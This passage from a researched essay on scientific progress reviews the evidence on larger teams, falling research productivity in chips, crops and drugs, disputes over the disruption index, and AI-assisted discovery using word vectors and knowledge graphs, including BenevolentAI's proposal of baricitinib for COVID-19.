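Jones answers most of these rival explanations by arguing that longer training and narrower expertise are hard to explain together. If a field's knowledge did not grow, people who studied for longer would end up knowing a larger share of it. Jones found that training lengthened while expertise narrowed, and none of the rival explanations accounts for both trends as simply as the burden of knowledge does. The rival factors may still have contributed to the growth of teams, and Jones does not estimate how much of that growth each one caused.

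A more recent test of Jones's account gave mixed results. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, sampled 47,959 articles in six fields. They estimate that teams grew by 37 per cent between 2010 and 2022, while the topics covered by a single paper moved closer together. Both changes fit Jones's account, but the established researchers in the sample had not become narrower. The range of topics in a researcher's previous five years of work was, if anything, slightly wider in 2019–2022 than in 2010–2014, by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the data are compatible with no change.

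That counts against the prediction of narrowing, at least over a decade. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers mostly worked in teams. A statistician who analyses data for heart specialists one year and kidney specialists the next will have a wide range of topics on her record, even if her expertise is narrow. Jones restricted his measure to solo inventors to avoid this problem.

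The burden can also shrink, because researchers don't have to learn everything their predecessors knew. Jones notes that a scientific revolution may simplify a field and better teaching may help people learn it faster. In the battery example, if a new theory let one textbook replace six of the 24, researchers would have 19 to learn.

### Small teams and large teams

Large teams may do a different kind of work from small ones. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, examined more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. The version published in *Nature* in 2019 covered about 65 million, but the figures below are from the 2017 version.

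They asked whether later researchers who cited a paper also cited the work it was built on. If they stopped citing the older work, the paper had *disrupted* its field, and if they went on citing both, it had *developed* what was there. The score is:

disruption = (later papers citing only this paper − later papers citing it together with its references) ÷ all later papers citing it or its references

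Suppose ten later papers cite a study or its references. Six cite only the study, two cite both, and two cite only the references. The study scores (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1.

A paper can score low and still be important. Wu and his colleagues contrast two famous physics papers with similar numbers of citations. One introduced a model of self-organised criticality, in which a system such as a sandpile drifts by itself towards the point of collapse. Most later papers that cited it did not also cite its references. The other reported turning sodium atoms into a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had predicted long before. Later papers almost always cited it along with earlier work, so it scored as development, but it helped Wolfgang Ketterle win a Nobel Prize.

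As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell steadily, by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5 per cent most cited, and 72 per cent more likely to write one among the 5 per cent most disruptive. Teams of ten were 50 per cent more likely than solo authors to produce highly cited papers, but theirs were rarely among the most disruptive.

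Small teams' papers may be more disruptive because these teams choose different topics or attract different people. To test this, Wu and colleagues compared papers that the same author had written in teams of different sizes, and controlled for subject matter. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained. But scientists may save their strangest ideas for papers they write alone, so the comparison doesn't show that cutting a team from ten people to two would make its next paper more disruptive.

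The measure is disputed. Huang and Xie find that large teams score lower mainly because they cite more references, and that the pattern reverses when reference lists are made equal in length. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, maintain that large teams still score lower after such corrections. The measure also gives mixed evidence on the burden of knowledge. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021) reports that in years with more new work, papers were less disruptive but patents were more disruptive.

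Other results in the 2017 study do not rely on the disruption score. Solo authors and small teams built on older and less popular work, while large teams drew on recent successes. Small teams also gained recognition later. On an index of delayed attention, papers by one or two people scored on average four times as high as papers by ten. Large teams need a steady flow of money and results, and Wu and colleagues suggest this need may make them less willing to risk failure.

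Giving grants to small teams may not be enough to encourage riskier work. In papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged support from major government agencies, small teams were as likely as large ones to develop existing ideas. This may be because reviewers prefer cautious proposals, applicants write what they expect reviewers to like, or teams feel bound to the plan they were paid to carry out.

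The study also measured how often papers drew on unusual combinations of journals, which is close to what Swanson was looking for. Larger teams made more of these combinations, up to about eight or ten members. Beyond that the number fell, and the largest teams made fewer than solo authors. Wu and colleagues infer that a paper is more likely to combine two distant ideas when a few people know both than when the knowledge is spread across many. A large team can include an expert on fish oil and an expert on Raynaud's without either knowing enough about the other's field to see the connection.

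## Falling research productivity and the dispute over it, 2012 to 2026

If researchers need longer training and more colleagues, each advance should cost more, and in drug development it does. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that American regulators approved roughly a hundredth as many new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research in 2010 as in 1950, which means the number halved about every nine years on average.

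Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, had named the trend Eroom's law. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The tools of drug research had been improving at a similar pace. DNA sequencing, for example, became cheaper at least as fast as computing did. Yet regulators kept approving 20 to 30 drugs a year, and companies spent more and more on each one.

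The 2012 paper proposed four causes. New drugs had to improve on the old ones, which it called the "better than the Beatles" problem, because a songwriter would struggle if every new song had to beat the Beatles and their records were free. Regulators had become more cautious. Companies tended to add money and staff to projects in the hope of finishing first. They had also moved from testing compounds on whole animals and patients to screening huge numbers of them against single molecules, although nobody understood most diseases well enough to know which molecule mattered.

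In his later essay, Scannell gives most weight to the first cause. When a drug's patent expires, its price often falls to around a tenth of the branded price, and the drug works as well as before. More than 90 per cent of American prescriptions are now for generic drugs, up from about a third in 1994. A slightly better blood-pressure pill would have to compete with them, so companies turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has a poor record.

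Those diseases also tend to lack good laboratory tests. Tests in infected animals predicted well which antibiotics would cure people, but the animal and cell tests for Alzheimer's and many cancers poorly predict what will help patients. Screening more compounds does little to make up for a bad test. If one compound in a hundred works and the test does no better than chance, one in a hundred of the compounds that pass will work, however many the laboratory screens.

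The trend broke around 2010, and annual approvals have roughly doubled since then, though the typical new drug suits fewer patients, partly because companies have moved towards rare diseases. Scannell thinks genetics explains much of the change, because a disease with a simple genetic cause is easier to reproduce in the laboratory. He calls the recovery modest compared with the earlier fall. The series counts every approval equally, whether it is for a drug that adds a few weeks of life or a vaccine that ends a pandemic.

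### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Drugs might be a special case, because few other products need a regulator's permission or years of human trials. Bloom and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere in a 2020 study in the *American Economic Review*.

Bloom and colleagues were testing an assumption in many theories of economic growth. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a fixed percentage rate forever, because every new idea makes the next one easier to produce. Charles Jones, later one of Bloom's co-authors, pointed out in 1995 that the number of American researchers had risen greatly but growth had not sped up. Defenders of the theory replied that a larger economy makes more kinds of product, so the number of researchers working on each one might not have changed. Bloom and colleagues had to study single products to check this.

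They counted effective researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. If companies hire less able, lower-paid people as they expand, the extra staff add less to the count.

For chips, they added up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. Chip density kept doubling every two years, which is 35 per cent a year on the continuously compounded scale that economists use. Effort rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. With the same growth and 18 times the effort, productivity must have fallen to one-eighteenth of its old level:

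productivity in 2014 ÷ productivity in 1971 = (35 ÷ 18) ÷ (35 ÷ 1) = 1 ÷ 18

Dividing the natural logarithm of 18, which is 2.89, by the 43 years gives a decline of 6.7 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues report 6.8 per cent, presumably because the factor was slightly more than 18. At that rate, productivity halves about every ten years.

The table gives some of their other results, from the 2017 working paper.

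| Area | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | Change a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Up 18 times | Down 18 times | −6.8% |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | Up 23 times | Down 52 times | −9.9% |
| Corn, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | Up 5.3 times | Down 12 times | −6.2% |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | Up 1.7 times | Up about 1.7 times | +1.3% |
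| Cancer, all publications | 1975–2006 | Up 3.5 times | Down 1.2 times | −0.6% |
| Cancer, clinical trials only | 1975–2006 | Up 14.1 times | Down 4.8 times | −5.1% |
| Whole American economy | 1930s–2000s | Up 23 times | Down 41 times | −5.1% |

The measured fall in research productivity depends on which research is counted. There are far more corn breeders than in 1969, but research spending on pesticides and herbicides has grown more slowly, so including it makes the decline less steep. For cotton, including it turns the decline into a rise. For chips, productivity fell by a factor of 8 when only semiconductor research is counted and by a factor of 26 under a broad definition. Counting only Intel's research gives a factor of 347, because Intel was a tiny company in 1971.

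The medical figures are the least reliable. Bloom and colleagues couldn't find research spending by disease, so they measured effort by the number of papers, or of papers reporting clinical trials, and output by years of life saved. In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 with just over one. But scientists who divide the same work into more papers will look less productive on this measure. The cancer series also rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s before it fell, so research in a field can get easier before it gets harder.

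They also counted new drugs, starting in 1970. Approvals per effective researcher fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, so that by 2014 they were down by a factor of 5 from 1970. Scannell describes the same turnaround using different data.

To find out whether these cases were typical, Bloom and colleagues examined publicly traded American companies, using growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker as a sign of new ideas. Among the 469 firms they could follow over three decades, sales growth per effective researcher fell by an average factor of 9.2, though it rose at about 12 per cent of them. The sample left out any decade in which a firm shrank, but when the team included such firms and counted their growth as 1 per cent, the fall was still nearly eightfold.

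Scannell warns that investors and researchers notice a drug company after it has had a success, and that its results then tend to drift back towards the average. A sample of well-known firms can therefore decline even if the industry does not. Listed companies are at least partly such a sample, so the firm data are weaker evidence than the data on chips or corn.

### Why chips fell so fast

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, although chips are the great success story of the period. Bloom and colleagues explain this with a formula in which research gets harder as a technology advances:

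research productivity = a constant ÷ (level already reached)^β

The number β measures how quickly research gets harder relative to growth. In chips, research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year while density grew by 35 per cent, so β is 7 ÷ 35, or 0.2. In the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year while the economy's productivity grew by about 1.5 per cent, so β is more than 3.

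With β at 0.2, each doubling of chip density lowers research productivity by only about 13 per cent. Over 43 years, chips went through 21 doublings, and these reductions compounded to an eighteenfold fall. In the economy as a whole, a single doubling would cut research productivity to about a tenth. Chip researchers therefore faced unusually mild diminishing returns, but their productivity still fell a long way because demand for better chips funded so many doublings.

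The formula also implies that growth depends on how fast the research workforce expands. If the number of researchers stopped rising, growth would gradually slow. Bloom and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to the global slowdown in the years before they wrote.

### The choice of yardstick

In a short blog post, the economist Brad DeLong agreed that progress was becoming harder by the definition Bloom and colleagues had chosen, which he called a "level-log specification", but asked why that should be the benchmark (DeLong 2017, *Should-Read*). In absolute terms, chip researchers were adding far more transistors than their predecessors had.

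Guzey, Rischel and colleagues quantify this in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Chips gained transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. If an idea is defined as something that adds a fixed number of transistors, semiconductor researchers became about 64,000 times more productive. The same data therefore support either an eighteenfold fall in productivity or an enormous rise, and the curve alone cannot show which definition of an idea is right.

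Bloom and colleagues used percentages because they wanted to know whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant percentage growth, as Romer's model assumes, and that question requires them. Percentages are less suited to supporting their claim, in a magazine article for managers, that "unique, original, and untapped ideas" are getting more expensive to find.

Readers who reject percentage growth as a measure can dismiss the chip result, but the choice between percentage and absolute growth matters less outside chips than the critics imply. Guzey and colleagues themselves point out that crop yields have risen in a straight line, by about the same number of bushels each year. A corn breeder who needs 23 times the effort to add the same number of bushels has become 23 times less productive in absolute terms. That fall is smaller than the 52-fold fall in percentage terms, but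 still large. Guzey and colleagues say that the productivity of the American economy has also grown in a straight line since 1950, and research effort there has risen much faster.

The medical results are more open to criticism. Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life gained rather than in percentage growth, because life expectancy tends to rise by a fixed number of years per decade. Guzey and colleagues object that this choice predetermines the result. If a researcher looks at how fast a field has advanced and then defines an idea so that the field produces ideas at a steady rate, productivity has to fall whenever the workforce grows. They calculate that medical research productivity fell by a factor of 1.9 when progress is measured in percentage terms, but rose by a factor of 1.2 if each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last.

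### Narrow cases and a blunt measure

Guzey and colleagues also doubt that much can be inferred from the cases about discovery in general. A study in an earlier century might have examined mechanical gears or vacuum tubes and found that each was becoming harder to improve, just before something better replaced it. Nicholas Bloom similarly said in an interview that it was fairly obvious that individual areas slow down, and that the real question was whether enough new ones appear to make up for it.

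Only the figures for the whole economy bear on that question. They rest on *total factor productivity*, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. New technology raises it, but so do better management and moving workers to more efficient firms. In the United States, total factor productivity fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 per cent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, though nobody thinks its technology got worse over that period.

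Free products cause a further problem. Wikipedia replaced encyclopedias that people had paid for, so it gave readers more and reduced measured output.

These are serious faults in a measure of innovation, particularly over a decade or in one country. They matter less when comparing the 1930s with the 2000s, because research effort rose 23-fold over that period. Growth in total factor productivity fell by less than half, so most of the 41-fold decline in research productivity comes from the rise in effort. The finding would be wrong only if the statistics missed most of the growth that new ideas caused, and missed a larger share of it in recent decades than before.

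The often-repeated claim that America must double its research effort every 13 years rests on an average over a long period. Research productivity fell more slowly between the 1980s and the 2000s, by a factor of 1.7, or by half about every 26 years.

Guzey and colleagues tried to eliminate the decline in research productivity for chips. They started with the count that includes only semiconductor research, which lowers the increase in effort from 18 times to 8. They then assumed that half of this research now concerns other devices, such as solar cells, and that the best people have left for software, leaving the average researcher a quarter as productive. If ageing companies also waste half their effort, productivity rises instead of falling. Only the first step uses data on the firms, and Guzey and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed stayed constant.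 Still, the exercise is a good reason not to treat "18 times" as precise.

Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their argument would be weaker if all the additional research had gone into improving existing products, while a constant number of people invented new ones as productively as ever. They think this unlikely, because nobody has explained why that number would stay constant as the population grew. They also note that established firms may be doing more research to defend their market position, which would lower the growth those firms get from their research without making ideas scarcer.

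### Who becomes a researcher

The research workforce has grown partly by drawing in people who would once have done other jobs. If the people best suited to research were already doing it, each wave of recruits will be less suited on average, and output per researcher will fall even if the problems have not become harder.

The economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu built a model of this process in 2024. According to the summary in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), research productivity in the model falls while workers with different abilities move from production into research, but the fall is temporary. This is because the share of people who do research can't rise for ever, and when it levels off, the average ability of researchers should stop falling.

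Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by pay to account for differences in talent, but they used the average income of male graduates, not the pay of researchers of constant ability. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able and earn less than a graduate of the old standard would. Dividing by too low a wage overstates the number of effective researchers. They got similar results when they divided by national income per person instead, which suggests that this error is small. But the method accounts for talent only if pay closely tracks talent for research, and people who are good at inventing things may earn about as much as people who are good at managing sales. It is therefore still unclear how much of the remaining fall in research productivity comes from who the researchers are.

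### More patents, less growth

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth. Fort and colleagues asked separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. They matched American patents to confidential Census Bureau records of private firms from 1977 to 2021. The records show the familiar pattern, with research spending three times higher and growth in sales per worker roughly flat.

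Patents per dollar of research nevertheless rose. So did two measures meant to allow for quality: citations from other firms, and the number of "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Among listed companies, which earlier studies had relied on, patents per dollar fell, but both quality measures rose. Those companies' share of patents had dropped from 63 to 55 per cent. The share of breakthrough patents from manufacturers, which Census research surveys favour, had dropped from 73 to 12 per cent.

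The return on an extra dollar of research spending can differ from the average return, so the team also estimated how much a firm's patenting changes when it spends more. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research budget by 10 per cent got about 2.6 per cent more patents. By the 2010s it got about 4.8 per cent more. This is a correlation, and a firm may raise its budget because it has just had a promising idea. But that would explain the trend only if such ideas had become more common or had a larger effect over time.

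They then tested the link from patents to growth and found that firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker. This relationship was strongest in the most recent years. The part of growth that firms' own patents didn't account for weakened, especially after 2002. One explanation they offer is that firms now gain less from ideas developed by other firms, which would suggest that the problem is in how ideas spread.

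Patents are an incomplete record of ideas. Companies keep some inventions secret and take out some patents mainly to block competitors. Fort and colleagues accept that the ideas that matter most for growth might be unpatented and increasingly hard to find, but the steady link between patents and growth makes this less likely.

The two teams also mean different things by research productivity, so both can be right. Suppose ten researchers add 10 patents in a year to a stock of 100, and later ten researchers add 20 in a year to a stock of 1,000. Each researcher now produces twice as many patents, but the stock grows by 2 per cent a year instead of 10. In the formula that Bloom and colleagues use, ideas per researcher can keep rising as long as β is below 1, even while percentage growth gets harder. Fort and colleagues have good evidence against the claim that a research dollar buys fewer inventions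 than it used to, but they haven't shown that a fixed number of researchers could sustain steady growth.

### Disruption in papers and patents

Patents and growth reveal little about basic science. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the disruption score to about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They counted citations in the first five years after publication. The score, which Wu and colleagues had used to compare small and large teams, is high when later work cites a paper without also citing the work it built on.

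Average disruption scores for papers in the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to 0 in 2010, and in the social sciences from 0.52 to 0.04. Scores for drug and medical patents fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. The number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed about the same. Scientists were publishing far more papers by 2010, so the highly disruptive ones made up a much smaller share.

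Vincent Holst and colleagues replied in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that missing data had produced the trend. The score subtracts later papers that cite both a study and its references. If the database lists no references for the study, there is nothing to subtract, and the score is 1 as soon as any paper cites it. Records without references are more common for older papers. Suppose 30 per cent of the papers from one year lack references and the rest score 0.1. The average is 0.37. If only 5 per cent lack them in a later year, the average drops to about 0.15, even though the rest still score 0.1.

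Holst and colleagues found that a plotting error had hidden these perfect scores in the original charts, although the averages still included them. Most of the source documents contained references that the database had failed to record. The decline still appeared when Holst and colleagues shuffled the citations at random but kept the records without references.

Funk, Park and Leahey answered in 2025 that the decline remains after removing every paper and patent without references. They pointed out that Holst's own statistical model, which accounts for such records, still shows a statistically significant fall, and that his team's database had nearly three times as many papers without references as theirs. But with millions of papers, even a very small decline can be statistically significant. The argument is now about whether the remaining decline is large enough to matter. Funk and his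 co-authors say it is, comparing it with major changes in how science works.

Longer reference lists may explain some of the remaining drop, since they lower the score through the same mechanical effect that Huang and Xie found when comparing large and small teams. The drop first reported, from 0.36 to 0, is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much originality has declined in physical science.

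### Which costs have risen

The evidence that research productivity has fallen is strongest for established lines of work. Improving chips or corn at the old percentage rate takes several times as much research as it did around 1970, and even critics of the chip figures doubt that the amount stayed constant. Developing a new drug also takes far more research than in 1950, although the trend has reversed since 2010. Across the whole economy, growth per unit of research effort has fallen a lot, but nobody has shown how much of this comes from harder problems and how much from who is recruited into research, ideas spreading less between firms, or faults in the growth statistics.

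The evidence for the broader claim that ideas are running out is much weaker. American firms get more patents for each research dollar than they did in the 1970s, and the evidence of fading originality in science that looked strongest depended heavily on missing references in the data. Even in drug research, Scannell says it is relatively easy to propose a treatment for a disease such as Alzheimer's. Companies spend the money on human trials to find out which few proposals work.

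## Predictions from word vectors and knowledge graphs, 2019 to 2023

Ranking links by the number of shared terms, as Arrowsmith did, tended to put broad words such as "blood" at the top. In the 2010s, researchers turned to programs that learn from text which terms are similar. Two terms can count as similar because they appear in similar sentences, even if they never appear together.

### How a word becomes a list of numbers

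Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, collected about 3.3 million abstracts published between 1922 and 2018 in more than 1,000 journals. They labelled about 1,100 by hand as relevant or irrelevant to inorganic materials, trained a classifier on those labels, and kept the 1.5 million abstracts it marked as relevant. A model trained on all of Wikipedia, with about ten times as much text, did much worse on questions about materials than one trained on the selected abstracts.

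The team then used a program called Word2vec to give each of roughly 500,000 words and phrases a *vector*, in this case a list of 200 numbers. Word2vec goes through the text, uses each word's numbers to predict which other words occur within eight places of it, and adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. The battery materials LiCoO2 and LiMn2O4 both tend to appear near words such as "cathodes" and "electrochemical", so their numbers end up similar. The program has no built-in knowledge of chemistry and treats "LiCoO2" as a string of characters like any other.

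The closeness of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

closeness = sum of the products of matching numbers ÷ (length of first vector × length of second vector)

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with "thermoelectric" at (3, 4), one compound at (4, 3) and another at (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. The first compound's closeness to "thermoelectric" is (12 + 12) ÷ 25, or 0.96, and the second's is (12 − 12) ÷ 25, or 0.

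In the real model, the five compounds closest to LiCoO2 were all cathode materials for lithium-ion batteries. Adding and subtracting vectors could also solve analogies. Subtracting the vector for the alloy NiFe from the vector for "ferromagnetic" and adding the vector for the alloy IrMn gave a result closest to "antiferromagnetic", which correctly describes IrMn. The model solved about half of the analogies of this type that the team tested.

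### Compounds that nobody had called thermoelectric

A thermoelectric material turns heat into electricity. The team ranked compounds by how close their vectors were to the vector for "thermoelectric". Some high-ranking compounds had never appeared in an abstract with that word or any related term, and the team treated these as predictions.

One was CsAgGa2Se4, which was strongly associated with "chalcogenide", "band gap", "optoelectronic" and "photovoltaic applications", as were many known thermoelectrics. This resembles the ABC model with many B terms, each weighted by the strength of its connections. The score estimates how likely a compound is to appear in an abstract with the word "thermoelectric". It therefore predicts what scientists will write, and indicates how well the compound works only if the two are correlated.

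The team checked the rankings against existing calculations of the *power factor*, which combines the voltage a material produces from a temperature difference with how well it conducts electricity. No abstract in their collection had linked any of the 7,663 candidates to thermoelectrics. The ten highest-ranked had an average power factor of 40.8, compared with 11.5 for all the candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics.

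They also compared the rankings with laboratory measurements of 83 materials. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship, the text-based ranking scored 0.59 for the power factor, and the physical calculations scored 0.31. The text-based score may be inflated, because researchers had already measured these materials, and abstracts praising the best of them may have been in the training text.

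The time-sliced test avoids that problem. Tshitoyan and colleagues trained 18 models, each on abstracts published before a different year from 2001 to 2018, and checked each model's top 50 predictions against later papers. On average, the predicted compounds were eight times as likely as random unstudied compounds to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. (Berkeley Lab, where most of the team worked, gave the figure as four times in its press release.) The predicted compounds were only three times as likely to be studied as random compounds with a band gap, an electronic property that most thermoelectrics need. Three is the fairer figure, because a chemist would use the band gap to narrow the search anyway.

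The model trained on abstracts from before 2009 ranked CuGaTe2 among its top five predictions for thermoelectric materials. Researchers first reported it as a thermoelectric in 2012, and it is now one of the best thermoelectrics known. Two others, ReS2 and CdIn2Te4, were reported as promising eight or nine years after the model would have listed them. Nobody had studied the remaining two by 2019, and both contain toxic or expensive elements.

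### What happened to the new predictions

The team also published 50 predictions from the full set of abstracts, but did not report making any of the compounds. They searched the literature by hand and found that other researchers had already studied 48 of the model's first 150 predictions as thermoelectrics, in papers missing from the team's collection. Almost a third of the apparent predictions were therefore rediscoveries. These rediscoveries show that the ranking identifies compounds that chemists find worth studying.

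The model's first choice, Li2CuSb, later attracted interest for a different use. *First-principle calculations on Li2CuSb* (2022) examined it computationally as a material for lithium-ion batteries.

Qu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Language Representation for Material Recommendation, Ranking, and Exploration*, automatically generated short descriptions of about 116,000 materials and converted them into vectors with language models trained on materials papers. They searched for materials similar to known thermoelectrics, ranked them by predicted properties, and followed up some of the recommendations with calculations and experiments. One of these, CuZn2GaTe4, was a new thermoelectric that might perform well after further work. It is close to a known material, since its formula is that of CuGaTe2 with two units of zinc telluride added.

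Word2vec gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so "this compound is thermoelectric" and "this compound is not thermoelectric" have almost the same effect on the compound's vector. Language models calculate a new vector for each context, so they can account for the "not". *Large Language Model Assisted Discovery of Optimal Dopants for Enhanced Thermoelectric Performance* (2026) uses language-model vectors to predict the performance of thermoelectric compounds from their formulas alone. Other researchers still work with word vectors. In *Word embeddings as autonomous predictors in materials design*, Radaković, Batalović and Novaković (2026) propose using the vectors of chemical elements to predict the properties of compounds, but warn that these vectors can change with the training text.

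### From a graph of proteins to baricitinib

A word vector combines all of a term's associations, while a *knowledge graph* records each one separately. The graph is a network in which each point is something like a drug, a protein or a disease, and each link represents a relationship, such as "this drug inhibits this protein". A user can follow a chain of links and check each one.

The London company BenevolentAI had built such a graph for developing new drugs. In January 2020, it used the graph to look for an existing drug that might treat COVID-19. That February, its staff published a proposal to use baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Smith, Oechsle and colleagues (2021), who all worked for the company, described the search in *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19*.

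The graph contained little about the new virus, so they used a text-reading program to add about 40,000 relationships from recent papers on coronaviruses. They then searched the graph for the human proteins most associated with the virus's activity and found 556. When they drew the known interactions between these proteins and narrowed the network to those linked with viral entry, they noticed a small cluster containing proteins involved in *endocytosis*, the process by which a cell draws in material from outside by folding its membrane around it. The team guessed the virus entered cells this way and added more proteins related to endocytosis and inflammation.

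The researchers wanted a drug that would block endocytosis, to keep the virus out of cells, and reduce the activity of cytokines, the signalling proteins that drive the dangerous inflammation of severe COVID-19. They searched for approved drugs that acted on proteins involved in both endocytosis and cytokine signalling, and found 16.

The next step was to estimate whether a normal dose would be strong enough. One important target was AAK1, an enzyme that helps control endocytosis. The table compares four of the drugs, using figures from Smith and colleagues, with all concentrations in nanomoles per litre. The concentration needed in cells is the concentration that occupies half of AAK1's binding sites in a test tube, multiplied by the factor by which the drug usually weakens in living cells.

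| Drug | Half-fills AAK1 in a test tube | Loss of strength in cells | Needed in cells | Peak free level in blood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib | 13 | 2–5 times | 26–66 | 68 |
| Sunitinib | 11 | 1–5 times | 11–55 | 8 |
| Fedratinib | 35 | 30–100 times | 1,000–3,500 | 170 |
| Ruxolitinib | 3,500 | 7 times | 25,000 | 45 |

Only baricitinib reached the estimated amount, and it only just reached the upper end of the range. Smith and colleagues admit that the method is "not very accurate". Sunitinib also fell far short of the level needed to reduce inflammation. Baricitinib was also easier to combine with the antiviral drug remdesivir, because the kidneys clear baricitinib while the liver breaks down remdesivir.

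The proposal combined two known facts about baricitinib. *Recent progress in discovery of novel AAK1 inhibitors* notes that researchers had reported as early as 2016 that the drug strongly inhibits AAK1. Doctors already prescribed it for arthritis because of its effect on inflammation. BenevolentAI's scientists did much of the combining themselves. They chose the questions, spotted the endocytosis cluster and decided which proteins to add. Smith and colleagues say the work took 48 hours and credit the partnership between the experts and the software.

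### What the trials found

By July 2021, two large randomised trials had reported favourable results. In the first, ACTT-2, 1,033 hospital patients received remdesivir with either baricitinib or a placebo. Smith and colleagues report that patients on baricitinib left hospital sooner and that 35 per cent fewer died, though they describe only the shorter stay as statistically significant. Among patients who needed high-flow oxygen or non-invasive ventilation, the median recovery time was 10 days with baricitinib and 18 with the placebo. The American drug regulator authorised the combination of baricitinib and remdesivir for emergency use in November 2020.

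The second trial, COV-BARRIER, added baricitinib or a placebo to standard care, which included steroids for 79 per cent of the patients. Of the 764 patients on baricitinib, 62 died, compared with 100 of the 761 on placebo. A third trial, ACTT-4, compared baricitinib with the steroid dexamethasone in patients who were all taking remdesivir. Its organisers stopped it early because it was unlikely to show a difference.

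These results are much better than those of fish oil for Raynaud's, and the company made its prediction before anyone knew the answer. But one success doesn't show how often predictions from knowledge graphs succeed. Smith and colleagues mention another team whose graph proposed 41 approved drugs for COVID-19. Of these, anti-inflammatory steroids showed some benefit and hydroxychloroquine generally did not. As far as Smith and colleagues knew, nobody had tested the rest in randomised trials.

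### Did baricitinib work for the predicted reason?

Baricitinib may have saved lives only by reducing inflammation, without keeping the virus out of cells. Reducing inflammation was the more obvious half of the prediction, because the drug already did that in arthritis. If that effect explains the whole benefit, the graph led to a good drug partly through a link to viral entry that did not help patients.

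Laboratory evidence supports both effects. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* (2026) reports that experiments confirmed that baricitinib acts on AAK1 and two related enzymes. Smith and colleagues cite studies in which the drug had an antiviral effect in small clumps of human liver cells. *COVID-19 and the potential of Janus family kinase (JAK) pathway inhibition* reports that in infected primates, the drug made immune cells in the lungs produce fewer inflammatory signals. None of these experiments shows which effect helped the patients.

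Smith and colleagues argue from the trials that baricitinib's antiviral effect mattered. In ACTT-4, where every patient took remdesivir, baricitinib did no better than a steroid. In COV-BARRIER, it improved on standard care that usually included steroids. The researchers find it "tempting to speculate" that baricitinib's antiviral action substituted for remdesivir's in COV-BARRIER. But patients in ACTT-4 received baricitinib instead of a steroid, while most in COV-BARRIER received it as well as one. Two drugs that reduce inflammation in different ways could do more together than either does alone, even if neither affects the virus.

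The timing also supports the simpler explanation. Severe inflammation usually sets in when the amount of virus is already falling, so an antiviral can help less by then, although very ill patients can keep shedding virus for weeks. A trial comparing baricitinib with ruxolitinib would be more informative, because ruxolitinib blocks the same main inflammatory enzymes but barely binds to AAK1. In these trials the drug helped patients, but the antiviral explanation remains unproven.

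### Forecasting from who works on what

A compound or drug becomes a published discovery only when somebody thinks of studying it. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) therefore included scientists in their model, a network in which each paper connected its authors to the materials and properties it mentioned.

A program then took random walks through this network. It might begin at "ferroelectricity", pick a paper that mentioned it, and move to one of the paper's authors. It would then pick another paper by that author and move to a material mentioned in it. Each walk imitates a way a scientist might come to connect the material with the property, through her own experience or a conversation with a co-author. After 250,000 walks for each property, Sourati and Evans removed the authors' names and gave the remaining sequences to Word2vec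 as if they were sentences.

They repeated the 2019 time-sliced test on the same 1.5 million abstracts, with a cut-off in 2001. On average, about twice as many of their top 50 predictions were correct as with the original word vectors. They also tested predictions for about 4,000 approved drugs and 100 diseases, and 43 per cent more were correct than with similar models that lacked author data.

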